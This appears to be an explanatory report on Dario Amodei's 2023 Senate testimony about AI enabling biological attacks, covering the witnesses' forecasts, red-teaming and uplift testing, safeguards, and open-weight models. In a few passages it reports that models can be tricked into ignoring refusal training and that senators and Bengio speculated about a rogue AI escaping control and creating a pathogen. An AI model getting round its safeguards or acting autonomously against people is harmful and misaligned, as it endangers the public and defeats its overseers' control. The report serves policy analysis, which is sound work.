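# Dario Amodei's July 2023 Senate testimony on AI and biological weapons

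## The hearing of July 25, 2023, and the terms needed to follow it

On July 25, 2023, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks within two to three years. He based the forecast on six months of testing that Anthropic had done with biosecurity experts, and on how fast AI systems were improving. Anthropic never published the details of those tests. Two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified alongside Amodei and also asked Congress to regulate AI.

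### The subcommittee and its witnesses

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law in 2023. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The committee's official record of the hearing, *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024), lists three other senators as present: Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Marsha Blackburn. The witnesses testified under oath, and the session lasted about two and a quarter hours.

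Blumenthal opened the hearing by saying that its goal was to move from general principles to specific recommendations and "to write real laws, enforceable laws." He already wanted licences for companies doing high-risk AI development, testing and auditing by outsiders, legal limits on some uses of AI in elections and nuclear warfare, and rules on disclosure. He had also concluded that the country needed some kind of regulatory agency to write rules and fund research into countermeasures. Hawley was also impatient for legislation, but he saw the danger in the control of AI by a handful of very large companies. A few weeks earlier, the two senators had introduced a bill to let Americans sue AI companies.

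Biology took up only part of the afternoon. Senator Richard Blumenthal's first question to the witnesses was about the 2024 election, and his office's press release, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also begins with election security. Other senators asked about telephone scams that use cloned voices, musicians' livelihoods, chip factories in Taiwan and the pay of Kenyan workers who had screened violent text for ChatGPT.

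Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, had founded the Mila research institute in Quebec. Russell taught at the University of California, Berkeley. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, described Bengio as a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Russell as co-author of the standard textbook on AI.

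Amodei had worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, before leading Anthropic. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. That month it had launched Claude 2 in the United States, a large language model (LLM), which is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described such models to the same subcommittee as "large-scale statistical prediction machines" (quoted in beSpacific's *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing*). Given a request, an LLM predicts a likely response, much as a phone suggests the next word, but on a far larger scale.

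Hawley pressed Amodei about Anthropic's backers. Press reports had said that Google invested $300 million for a stake of at least 10 percent, and Amodei said this sounded broadly correct. He added that Google controlled no board seats and that the relationship was mainly about computing hardware. On the day of the hearing, Axios' *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023) described Anthropic as slower than its rivals to release products and cited *The New York Times*' description of it as the "White-Hot Center of AI Doomerism." Amodei therefore testified as the head of a company that sold AI and was known for fearing it.

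### What had happened in the spring and summer of 2023

The hearing was the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *The Future is Here* (2023). The same subcommittee had held the best known of the earlier hearings on May 16, with Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as witnesses. Blumenthal opened that hearing by playing a recording of remarks that ChatGPT had written, in a voice that software had cloned from his floor speeches. He called the session the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

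In May, Altman proposed that the government license and test AI models "above a threshold of capabilities" (CNN, 2023). When Ossoff asked which capabilities he meant, Altman was reluctant to say but offered two examples. One was a model that could help create new biological agents (The Washington Times, 2023). So the subcommittee had heard biology suggested as a trigger for regulation ten weeks before Amodei appeared. Altman offered the example "in the spirit of just opining" and gave no date or test results.

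On July 21, four days before the hearing, President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to announce voluntary promises. The White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists biosecurity and cybersecurity among the most significant risks that testing before release should guard against, and says that independent experts would do part of this testing.

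The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. In the first, the companies promised red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system do harm in order to find its weaknesses before others do. The testers were to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, including the ways AI systems can "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use." Amodei also warned of a lower barrier to entry. Seven companies and the White House had therefore put this worry in writing before the hearing, as a risk to test for, without saying how near it was.

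The commitments had gaps. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, and the text gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of the existing level. In effect, the companies made promises about their next frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. They also agreed to publish the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, but only as far as was responsible, which in biology can mean publishing very little. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the research organisation GovAI, pointed out that the text does not say how the results of red teaming should affect a decision to release a model. A company could find a danger, report it in general terms and release the model anyway without breaking the commitments. At the hearing, Blumenthal praised the commitments as a start, but in the same speech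 he called them "unspecific and unenforceable."

### Why knowledge counted as a barrier

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023) bases its case for worry on the observation that some steps in the misuse of biology require knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks and that takes a high level of specialised expertise. Amodei told the senators that this was one of the things keeping people safe from attacks. On this view, few people can mount a large attack because few have the training, and most of those who have it do not want to hurt anyone. If a machine supplied the training, far more of the people who want to carry out such an attack might be able to.

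A simple calculation shows why Amodei's forecast concerned *all* the missing knowledge. Suppose a project has ten steps with independent outcomes, and an untrained person has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at each. That person will complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts. If the chance at every step rises to 80 percent, the figure becomes about one in nine. But if even one step remains impossible, the project will fail, however good the help with the other nine. In real projects, people can repeat a failed step or look for a way around it. Still, the example shows how partial help from an AI system could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which gaps remain.

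LLMs seemed likely to close some of these gaps because they can explain a technical paper in plain words, combine material from several fields and answer follow-up questions about the reader's own problem. With a search engine, the reader has to understand existing pages and fit them together without help. An LLM is also available at any hour, and its user need not approach a human expert who might become suspicious.

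The main reason for doubt is tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by doing or by being shown. Laboratory work depends on it, just as baking well takes more than a good recipe. An LLM learns mostly from text, so it may be weakest on skills that nobody has written down. But an LLM that can discuss each failed attempt might still help someone learn faster, even though it can't show them how to hold an instrument. Much of the later dispute over Amodei's forecast is about how far LLMs can make up for missing tacit knowledge, which can't be settled without evidence. Knowledge, whether tacit or written, is also only one barrier. An attacker needs materials, equipment, money, time and the will to do it, and a chatbot's explanations supply none of these directly.

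### An earlier warning: Jason Matheny in March 2023

In his written testimony, Amodei refers the senators to one earlier witness, Jason Matheny, who he says had mentioned "some similar concerns." Matheny was the president of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, and had previously worked on technology and national security in the White House. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, his testimony to the Senate's homeland security committee on March 8, 2023, Matheny (2023) said that AI posed grave security challenges for which the country was unprepared, and named the design of advanced biological weapons as one of three. The last of his eight recommendations was to spend more on biosecurity and biodefence, because AI might help to design pathogens much more destructive than those in nature.

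Matheny's warning resembles Amodei's less than the citation suggests. His testimony concerned how bad a weapon could become, and in answering questions he worried mainly about states, which already have laboratories and trained staff. His example of AI, in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Amodei's concern was how many people could carry out an attack, and he was discussing general-purpose LLMs. Either danger could arise without the other. For example, a tool that helps only experts might make the worst possible weapon worse while leaving the number of capable attackers almost unchanged.

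At that hearing, Matheny made an argument much like Amodei's, but about computer hacking. He said that if LLMs kept getting better at writing software, far more people with much less skill might be able to carry out attacks that only governments could carry out at the time. He also urged special caution about "open sourcing" LLMs that people could misuse. Blumenthal, who also sits on that committee and had asked the question, replied that open sourcing was one way to get the transparency he wanted from technology companies, but by July he was asking witnesses about its dangers.

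### How to tell whether an AI model helps

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have, usually the internet. If 20 of 100 people finish a task with the internet alone, and 30 of 100 similar people finish it with the internet and an LLM, the uplift is 10 percentage points, and success is one and a half times as likely. The ratio sounds more alarming when the starting figure is tiny, so it helps to know both numbers.

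Measuring uplift requires a control group of people who attempt the same task under the same conditions but without the AI model. Such an experiment is called an uplift trial. Red teaming usually has no control group. An expert who questions a model can establish that it gives correct and worrying answers, but cannot tell from those answers alone whether a novice would have found the same information elsewhere or could use it. Amodei's remark about Google and textbooks is a claim about uplift, because it implies that the model supplied something an ordinary search would not.

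The answer also depends on which version of a model people use. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Amodei said that Anthropic had already trained its models to be less likely to answer potentially harmful biological questions, and had built systems to identify and disrupt users who broke its rules. A model without its safeguards may therefore be much more dangerous than the product the public can buy. Researchers can test the unprotected version to learn what the technology can do, and the released version to learn what an ordinary customer could get from it.

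An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set during training, are public, so anyone can run and alter it outside the developer's control. People at the hearing called this "open source", a phrase Amodei thought a bit of a misnomer because it suggests small developers sharing code, when the models in question cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. He told the senators that a company running a model on its own computers can watch how people use it, change what it will do and cut off users who misuse it, but can do none of this once the parameters are public.

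The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026. The forecast can now be compared with what AI systems turned out to be able to do, and with experiments run since he made it.

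## What Amodei told the senators, in writing and aloud

Amodei gave the subcommittee his forecast twice on July 25, in a six-page written statement and in a short opening speech. The two versions differ in ways that affect how to judge the forecast now. He also returned to the dates several times while answering questions.

### Why he put the medium term first

In his written testimony, Amodei sorted the risks of AI into three groups by when he expected them. The short-term risks, already present or nearly so, were bias, factual errors, propaganda, and threats to privacy and copyright. Medium-term risks would come in two to three years, when AI systems might be much better at science and engineering. People could then misuse them to cause large-scale destruction, particularly through biology, and the balance of power between nations could shift. Long-term risks came from systems that act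 in the world with little human direction, and at the extreme included a threat to all of humanity. He noted that unemployment did not fit neatly into any one group.

Amodei wanted the senators to concentrate on the medium term. Short-term risks were in the news every day, and Congress was already considering proposals about them. He took the long-term risks seriously enough to have signed a public statement about them, as had Bengio and Russell, but he thought they were too abstract and distant to make policy about easily, and that dealing with nearer dangers would be good practice for handling them. In his speech he said that the medium-term risks presented "an alarming combination of imminence and severity." He was arguing about what to do first, not that a biological attack would be worse than losing control of AI. He suspected that hacking, chemistry and nuclear technology might pose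 similar problems, but biology was the field Anthropic had spent six months studying.

### Two versions of the forecast

In both his written statement and his spoken testimony, Amodei said that the models of 2023 could fill in some of the difficult steps towards a biological weapon, though "incompletely and unreliably." Extrapolating to the systems of two to three years later, he saw a "substantial risk" that they would "be able to fill in all the missing pieces." The written statement adds the condition "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place." Amodei wrote that this could "greatly widen the range of actors with the technical capability" for a large-scale biological attack.

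According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he left out the condition when he spoke and described the result more strongly, as "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks."

The missing condition is the bigger change. The written forecast describes a danger that developers and lawmakers can prevent. It would be consistent with models having all the necessary knowledge in 2026 but nobody being able to get it out of them. The spoken forecast does not allow for that outcome. The change in the result is subtler. A person can have the technical capability for an attack and never attempt one, whereas "carry out" suggests actual attacks. Strictly, though, Amodei was still talking about what people would be able to do.

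He was probably shortening the forecast for time, though anyone who heard only the opening speech heard the stronger version. In his next sentences, he described the protections Anthropic had added to its own models and asked for laws, which would make little sense if nothing could reduce the danger. The written statement's introduction also attaches no condition when it speaks of "extraordinarily grave threats to US national security" over the next two to three years. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), posted the next day, restored the condition by expressing worry that these risks were near-term "if unmitigated."

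Amodei didn't say how many more people he meant, or put a number on "substantial risk." He came closest to a number in an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, when he said he wouldn't call it 100 percent and that "it could be 50-50." Nobody could tell from a single outcome whether those odds were right.

He also told Patel what he had meant by missing pieces, because he felt that various people had misunderstood. He meant steps that were scattered across many textbooks or appeared in none. These included some tacit knowledge, such as knowing why a laboratory procedure has gone wrong and what to change. He was not particularly worried when a chatbot said something frightening that anyone could find with a search engine. For his forecast to come true, a model would therefore have to help with troubleshooting as well as recite facts.

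### The dates

Two to three years from the hearing meant July 2025 to July 2026. Blumenthal had already shortened this to two years in his opening speech, and said it might be less. When he later asked about countermeasures, Amodei replied that the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years." "Likely" is stronger than "substantial risk", and Amodei didn't explain the difference.

Near the end, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things that Congress should do at once. Amodei said that whatever it did had to happen fast, and that for the biological risks he "would really target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024." He could have meant when the danger would arrive or the deadline for being ready for it. He may well have meant both, because he immediately added that without restraints on what people could do with AI systems, a condition he had left out of his speech, "we're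 going to have a really bad time." A few minutes later, in a reply about open-weight models, he again gave an estimate of two to three years, this time "for the frontier models", which allows for the possibility that less advanced models could become dangerous later.

If 2025 and 2026 are read as calendar years, the period ends in December 2026, five months after the original window. Amodei mentioned 2024 only as an outside possibility, so the absence of such a danger that year is weak evidence against his forecast. The company post said two to three years "rather than five or more." His central estimate hardly changed, although his confidence in it seemed to vary between answers. July 2026, with a few months' allowance, is a fair date for judging the forecast.

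### Three claims that evidence can test

The forecast combines three claims, about knowledge, people's abilities and safeguards, and some could be right while others are wrong.

**Models will supply the missing knowledge.** The best support would come from experts who took a model without safeguards through every difficult step and found its answers accurate often enough to rely on, and better than what a search engine would have given them. Anthropic listed the comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run. High marks in biology exams would be weaker evidence, because exams mostly test textbook knowledge. The claim would be wrong if the models of mid-2026 still failed at an essential step or gave fabricated answers. Amodei told Patel that such fabrications were keeping people safe in 2023. Outsiders will struggle to settle whether models can supply *all* the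 missing pieces, since Anthropic never published its list of them. Amodei, who was not a neutral judge, gave his view in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, about halfway through the window he had forecast. He wrote that LLMs were approaching the knowledge needed for the whole process, or might already have it.

**More people will then be able to carry out an attack.** Testing this claim requires evidence about people as well as models. Uplift trials would support it if novices with an LLM completed realistic laboratory work that the control group could not. The claim would look weak if both groups failed, or if only trained biologists improved. No ethical trial can include a real weapon, so even a positive result would leave a gap between the tasks tested and an attack. In the January 2026 essay, Amodei put the effect in mid-2025 at "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood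 of success" in several relevant areas, but gave no baseline. He also thought that models without safeguards were probably close to being able to guide someone with a science or engineering degree, but not one in biology, through the whole process.

The absence of attacks is weak evidence about this claim, because people who could carry one out may not want to. Amodei called this gap between AI being useful for an attack and people being willing to attack the best objection to his worries, and one he had rarely seen raised. Many violent people may lack the patience for months of work, or may not want a weapon that could infect them and is hard to aim at particular victims. He didn't expect an attack as soon as one became widely possible, but he thought the risk was serious when added up over millions of people and several years. That is reasonable, but it means a few years without an attack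 can't refute him, so most of the evidence has to come from the laboratory trials. An actual attack would support the claim only if AI had given the attackers help they could not otherwise have had.

**The danger depends on missing safeguards.** Amodei would be right about this if the same model gave substantial help with its safeguards off and very little with them on, even to people trying hard to get around them. He would be wrong if determined users regularly defeated the safeguards, because the danger would remain with them in place. He would also be wrong if a model without safeguards were of little use to an attacker, because the safeguards would have nothing to prevent. Years without an attack could mean either that the safeguards worked or that they weren't needed, so researchers have to test unprotected models too.

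Amodei told Patel that training a model to refuse leaves worrying knowledge and abilities in the model, which is only trained not to output them. In 2026 he accepted that people can trick any model into ignoring this training. Anthropic had therefore added a separate filter to block dangerous answers, but not every company had done so. One company's precautions also protect only its own models. In his written testimony, Amodei warned that bad actors could build their own AI, steal one or adapt an open-weight model. Removing the danger would therefore require protecting every sufficiently capable model. In November 2026, Amodei still maintained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) that whether someone can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and testing.

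### What he asked Congress to do

Amodei's first recommendation was to secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make advanced chips to the chips and the finished models on companies' servers. He wanted to keep the technology away from bad actors while preserving the American lead. He also wanted frontier developers to be required to meet strict cybersecurity standards. About a week after the hearing, Patel asked him whether Anthropic could protect Claude 2 from a government that made stealing it a top priority, and Amodei said the government would succeed.

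Hawley was more interested in the chips and asked whether the United States should restrict or ban components made in China. Amodei said he knew little about that and worried more about where American products ended up. He agreed that dependence on Taiwan was a danger. He thought new chip factories in the United States might take five to seven years, while some of the "very scary applications" of AI might be only two to three years away.

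Amodei's second recommendation, the one most relevant to biology, was that new and more powerful models should have to pass safety tests at regular points during training and again before release. He wanted some of the testers to come from outside the company, including national security experts in government. Biological, cyber and radiological misuse would have priority, but the same system could later check for bias, threats to privacy or a model's ability to escape human control. Amodei compared AI models to cars and airplanes, which are very useful but can kill people if badly designed. The companies had promised some testing at the White House four days earlier, but he wanted the law to require it and to stop the release of models that failed.

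Amodei expected some of the tests to be wrong. A model might pass and then prove dangerous, perhaps more than once, so he told the senators they also needed a way to recall or modify models after release. When Blumenthal asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers, Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise. But he thought it mattered more that regulators could change the tests as they learned, and he compared the state of knowledge to the first few years of flying.

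Because of that ignorance, his third recommendation was public funding for the science of measurement. Developers could not easily find all of a model's bad behaviour without releasing it widely, and wide release creates the risk. Without good measurements, he said, regulation would be "a rubber stamp." He suggested funding the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that specialises in measurement, and the proposed National AI Research Resource, which would help more researchers study AI. His written testimony named NIST as the agency to oversee the work, but he said at the hearing that he didn't mind whether Congress created a new agency or extended the powers of existing ones, so long as it acted quickly.

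Amodei admitted in his written statement that, because AI systems were so hard to control, there was "a real possibility" that rigorous standards would cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this might be necessary. He hoped instead that companies would race to be the first able to release the next generation of AI safely. He did not repeat the admission in the hearing room, and in his speech said only that it would be difficult to balance reducing AI's risks with maximising its benefits.

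Amodei's policy changed after 2023. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explained that Anthropic had settled on transparency as the right approach for 2023 and 2024. Developers would disclose their safety procedures and test results, and stricter laws could follow when the risks were clearer, because rules written too early might miss the real dangers. This was much milder than the compulsory tests he had proposed to the senators in July 2023. The essay again called for compulsory outside testing, with government power to block a release, and still compared AI models to airplanes. In September 2026 he went further and urged companies to slow frontier development, which in 2023 he had been willing to accept as a side effect. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, by the journalist Lexie White, reported that other major developers backed him.

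### Why Anthropic builds AI at all

At the start of his written testimony, Amodei asked why anyone would develop AI if the risks were so severe. He gave three reasons. First, AI could bring enormous benefits, such as faster progress against cancer and cheaper energy. Second, if the United States gave it up, adversaries who did not share American values would take over its power and risks. Third, the best protections against powerful AI often use powerful AI themselves, so a company at the frontier is well placed to develop them and anticipate dangers.

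The first two answers are reasons for somebody in the United States to build AI, and only the third is a reason for a company like Anthropic to do it. The third has some force, since a company without a frontier model could not have run the same tests on one. But it also suits a company that wants to sell frontier models. Another competitor may also push its rivals to move faster, and Patel raised much the same worry in August 2023. Amodei replied that the downsides were "not zero", but that Anthropic had not caused the previous year's acceleration and that Google's reaction to it might have mattered ten times more.

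## What Bengio, Russell and the senators said about the danger

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell agreed with Amodei that AI could help people make biological weapons and that Congress should regulate it. Neither reported tests of his own or gave a date for the biological danger. Both knew a great deal about how AI systems work and how fast they were improving, but they relied on other people's published work for biology. Their support shows that some leading AI researchers shared Amodei's worry, but it adds little evidence that his forecast for 2025 or 2026 was right. The three witnesses were also not a representative sample of expert opinion, since all had already signed the same public statement about the risk of human extinction from AI.

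### Bengio's timeline and his four factors

Bengio's main subject was AI that equals or surpasses people at most mental tasks. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, estimated that it would probably arrive in a few years to a couple of decades. He had previously expected it to take a few decades to a century, but changed his mind when systems such as ChatGPT improved much faster than he had expected. He worried most about the short end of the range, because he thought scientists, regulators and international organisations would probably not be ready if human-level AI came within five years.

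Amodei's forecast requires much less than this. An AI system could know enough biology to help an attacker and still be worse than people at many other things, so Bengio's range neither supports nor contradicts the forecast. Bengio (2023), in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, gave a shorter range for misuse, which he estimated would directly threaten democracy and national security in one to three years. The statement was for a federal advisory committee that met on August 3, nine days after the hearing. His estimate is close to Amodei's two to three years, but it covers misuse in general rather than biology specifically.

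Bengio's explanation of why misuse is hard to prevent applies to biology. In his written testimony, he separated an AI system's goals from its ability to achieve them. A user can replace a harmless instruction with a malicious one, and the system can then use the same ability for the new goal. A system that has learned from molecular biology data to design medicines could also help design a weapon. Like Amodei, Bengio expected AI to put such abilities within reach of many more people, including people without expertise.

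Bengio named four factors that governments could influence to make major harm less likely. Access is who can use or alter powerful AI, and under what rules. He compared it to flying passenger jets, which only a few trained and trusted people may do. Alignment is whether a system acts as its operators intend and in line with society's values. Intellectual power depends on a system's algorithms and on the computing power and data used to train it. Scope of action is the harm a system could do, directly or through people, given society's defences. For example, an AI that controls weapons can do more damage than one that controls a building's heating.

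Amodei's concern about biology falls mostly under access and intellectual power. It is harder to place under alignment, because Bengio's definition requires a system to follow its operator's intentions and respect society's norms. If the operator wants a biological weapon, the system can't do both. Bengio's long list of possible rules included licences for people with access to highly capable systems, and automatic screening of users' requests for signs of terrorism. Only one item dealt with biology itself, and it would have governments monitor and restrict how biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies share sensitive data and create modified organisms.

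He estimated that good regulation might make a rogue AI, one that acts against people and escapes their control, about 100 times less likely to appear. He didn't show the senators how he had reached that figure, so it is best treated as a strong opinion. He said some risk would remain, especially from people who ignore the rules, so he wanted governments to fund research on countermeasures.

Bengio wanted several highly secure laboratories in different countries to do this research under multilateral oversight. He argued that no single laboratory could be sure of finding the right approach. He also worried that one of the governments involved might stop being democratic, and he didn't want that country to be the only one working with superhuman AI. He said the laboratories should not be run for profit and should bring AI researchers together with specialists in national security and in biological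 and chemical weapons. He suggested the G7 or the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a possible starting point. Some of the work would have to stay secret, but he wanted every country, including China, to accept basic safety rules. He did not say what a countermeasure to a biological attack would look like.

### Russell's proposal to recall dangerous systems

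Russell had spent a decade studying how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. His most specific proposal to the senators resembled a recall of cars or food. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) argued that a company should have to withdraw an AI system immediately if it behaves in certain unacceptable ways, and might also have to pay a fine. At the hearing, he said this should apply to "anything from defaming real individuals to helping terrorists build biological weapons." The White House commitments were weaker, because the companies had promised only to give such dangers significant attention.

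A system would stay off the market until its maker could show that it would never break the rule again. Russell said this could put a company out of business, which would give developers a very strong reason to understand how their systems work, or to redesign them if they couldn't. He estimated that about $10 billion a month was going into companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines that match or exceed people in every relevant way. No government agency could spend that much on safety, so he wanted to make the companies spend it.

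Applied strictly, Russell's rule might have removed every leading chatbot from the market in 2023. He wrote that training based on human feedback made ChatGPT less likely to help with biological weapons, but did not reduce such answers to zero. He would probably have accepted the chatbots' removal. He thought a company should have to show that its product meets safety requirements, and if it could not, "so be it." He told the senators that developers could not excuse a failure by saying that LLMs have no notion of truth and are only trying to help.

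A regulator would still have to decide what counts as help, because Russell's rule does not distinguish the kind that worried Amodei from the kind a terrorist could get from a biology textbook. A recall may also come too late if the first violation is a real attack, though Russell supported licensing and outside testing too. Blumenthal liked the idea of recalls but had seen consumers ignore them when he was Connecticut's attorney general, so he wanted "a cop on the AI beat" to enforce them. Even with enforcement, no company could recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

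Russell supported Amodei but had doubts about LLMs. He thought they were probably one part of what AGI would require, and that more data and computing power were unlikely to be enough by themselves. LLMs made things up and had difficulty with complex plans. His own research group had shown that an average player could beat Go programs rated far above the best human by playing in an unusual style. Russell took this as a sign that apparently superhuman abilities may fail in unfamiliar situations. He did not apply the point to Amodei's "straightforward extrapolation", but it is a reason to be careful with it, since laboratory work is full of unfamiliar situations.

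Russell thought it would be foolish to rely on these weaknesses lasting. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that it was far better to prepare early than too late. This is a good argument for acting before the evidence is complete, but it doesn't establish whether the danger from biology would arrive in two years or twenty.

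### The evidence they cited about biology

Bengio and Russell both cited the same classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in their written statements. Bengio mentioned it as a case of people without expertise drawing dangerous advice out of GPT-4, then the most advanced model behind ChatGPT. Russell quoted its findings at length and called them disturbing.

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which three groups spent an hour asking several chatbots for help with causing a pandemic. Each group had three or four students and instructors, none with graduate-level scientific training. The groups worked independently, then reported what they had learned. The exercise showed that people without scientific training could get worrying answers and that the chatbots' safeguards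 were weak.

The classroom exercise could not show how much the chatbots had helped, because no control group attempted the task without them and the students could also use search engines on their own devices. The students had already heard experts discuss the danger, so they may have known better than most people what to ask. They only gathered information, and nobody tested whether they could use it in a laboratory, where tacit knowledge would matter. Soice and colleagues were open about this, calling their work "a qualitative classroom exercise" and not a rigorous experiment. Neither Bengio nor Russell mentioned that caveat to the senators.

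Russell also cited a 2022 paper in which researchers used a drug-discovery system to design toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. This result has little bearing on whether a general-purpose LLM could guide an untrained person through a biological project, because the system was a specialised tool for scientists, the molecules were chemicals, and their toxicity was only predicted.

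Neither Bengio nor Russell said much about biology at the hearing. Bengio didn't mention it in his opening speech, and Russell mentioned it only as an example of a reason for a recall. *My testimony in front of the U.S. Senate*, Bengio's short version of his testimony for the public, lists new biological weapons alongside disinformation and cyberattacks among the concerns that had been raised. The two professors did not independently confirm Anthropic's findings. They added one small, publicly described exercise to the evidence from Anthropic's much longer, unpublished study.

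### What each senator asked about

In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Blumenthal is the only senator who raises biological risk. In his opening speech, he said that when he talked to people about AI, the image of an out-of-control device copying itself and perhaps creating "pandemic-grade viruses" gripped them. He said the witnesses' written statements reinforced such nightmares. He also attributed the two-year estimate for biology to "a number of" the witnesses, though only Amodei had given one.

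In his next round of questions, Blumenthal turned from human attackers to AI acting alone. He suggested that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, and said it made him think of an AI that could "on its own, develop a pandemic virus" or decide to contaminate Washington's water supply. He told the witnesses that they had described such things themselves. Bengio's written statement includes a similar scenario, in which an autonomous AI arranges the creation of a deadly pathogen with the help of people who might not realise what they are doing. But he called this a more extreme future case and gave no separate date for it.

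Amodei had made no such forecast for 2025 or 2026. He replied that the risks from truly autonomous models were further away than the biological ones, though perhaps not by much. Bengio also corrected the timetable, reminding Blumenthal that superhuman AI might take a couple of decades.

The two dangers need partly different protections. Safeguards against misuse are meant to stop people from using a chatbot to do harm. If the AI itself chooses to do harm, limiting who can talk to it may achieve very little, and its makers have to be able to control it or shut it down. Safety tests before release could help with both.

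The summary published by Senator Richard Blumenthal's office gives his version of the danger. It puts his remark about a virus under a heading about autonomous and rogue AI, reduces Amodei's answer to a point about autonomous models, and omits the forecast of two to three years. Someone who read only the summary would not learn that Amodei had warned about people misusing AI to carry out biological attacks. Blumenthal did return to that danger late in the hearing, when he asked who should be allowed to test AI models.

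Hawley asked mostly about money and power. He brought up Google's stake in Anthropic and Microsoft's reported stake of nearly 49 percent in OpenAI, and asked whether Google planned to build Claude into its search engine. Amodei said this was not happening at the time, but he couldn't speak for the future. On national security, Hawley asked about chips and a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Russell said he understood there were plans to sabotage Taiwan's chip factories if China invaded, and Hawley replied that this would be the best case. Hawley then turned to the Kenyan workers who had screened disturbing text for ChatGPT for an average of between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour, which he called "old-fashioned, disgusting, immoral labor exploitation."

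Hawley also unintentionally prompted Amodei's warning about 2025 and 2026 when he asked what Congress should do right away. He then asked whether AI companies should pay people for the use of their personal data.

Amy Klobuchar focused on elections. She thought a small label at the end of a fake video of a politician would not be enough, and Russell suggested a big red frame around any image made by a machine. She also asked about criminals who clone a grandchild's voice to get money from a grandparent, and about giving researchers access to social media companies' data. Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy, children's safety online and the livelihoods of musicians in her state, Tennessee. When she asked whether the AI industry was mature enough to regulate itself, Russell said no. Jon Ossoff doesn't speak in the transcript.

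This doesn't mean that the other senators dismissed the biological danger. Klobuchar and Blackburn each had only one seven-minute turn, and both used it for subjects on which they were already working on bills. No senator challenged Amodei's forecast or asked what evidence would prove it wrong. When Blumenthal praised the hearing's "bipartisan unanimity" at the end, he meant agreement on the need for federal guidance on AI. The transcript shows that agreement, but it shows only one senator taking an interest in biological weapons. Later bills are better evidence of what Congress took from the warning.

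### The exchange about open-weight models

Blumenthal's last main question was about models that anyone can download. He and Hawley had already raised the subject with Meta. In February 2023, Meta had offered an LLM called LLaMA to approved researchers, and within days the full model was on a public file-sharing network. In a June 6 letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the two senators wrote that Meta seemed not to have made any meaningful assessment of the risk beforehand (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked what precautions it had taken and whether it had a policy on when a model was too capable to make public.

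The senators' letter listed spam, fraud, malware, invasions of privacy and harassment as possible misuses, but did not mention biological weapons. As an example of weak safeguards, the senators said that LLaMA wrote a message in which someone pretended to be the recipient's son, in trouble and asking for money. ChatGPT refused to write it. They also fairly described the case for openness, which is that more people can find and fix the flaws in a public model and that a few large companies are less likely to dominate the field.

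At the hearing seven weeks later, Blumenthal again acknowledged these benefits. As an example of abuse, he cited an image generator that people had altered to make sexual pictures without the subjects' consent. He said Meta had documented more safety work for the second version of LLaMA, but he suspected that business interests were driving its decisions.

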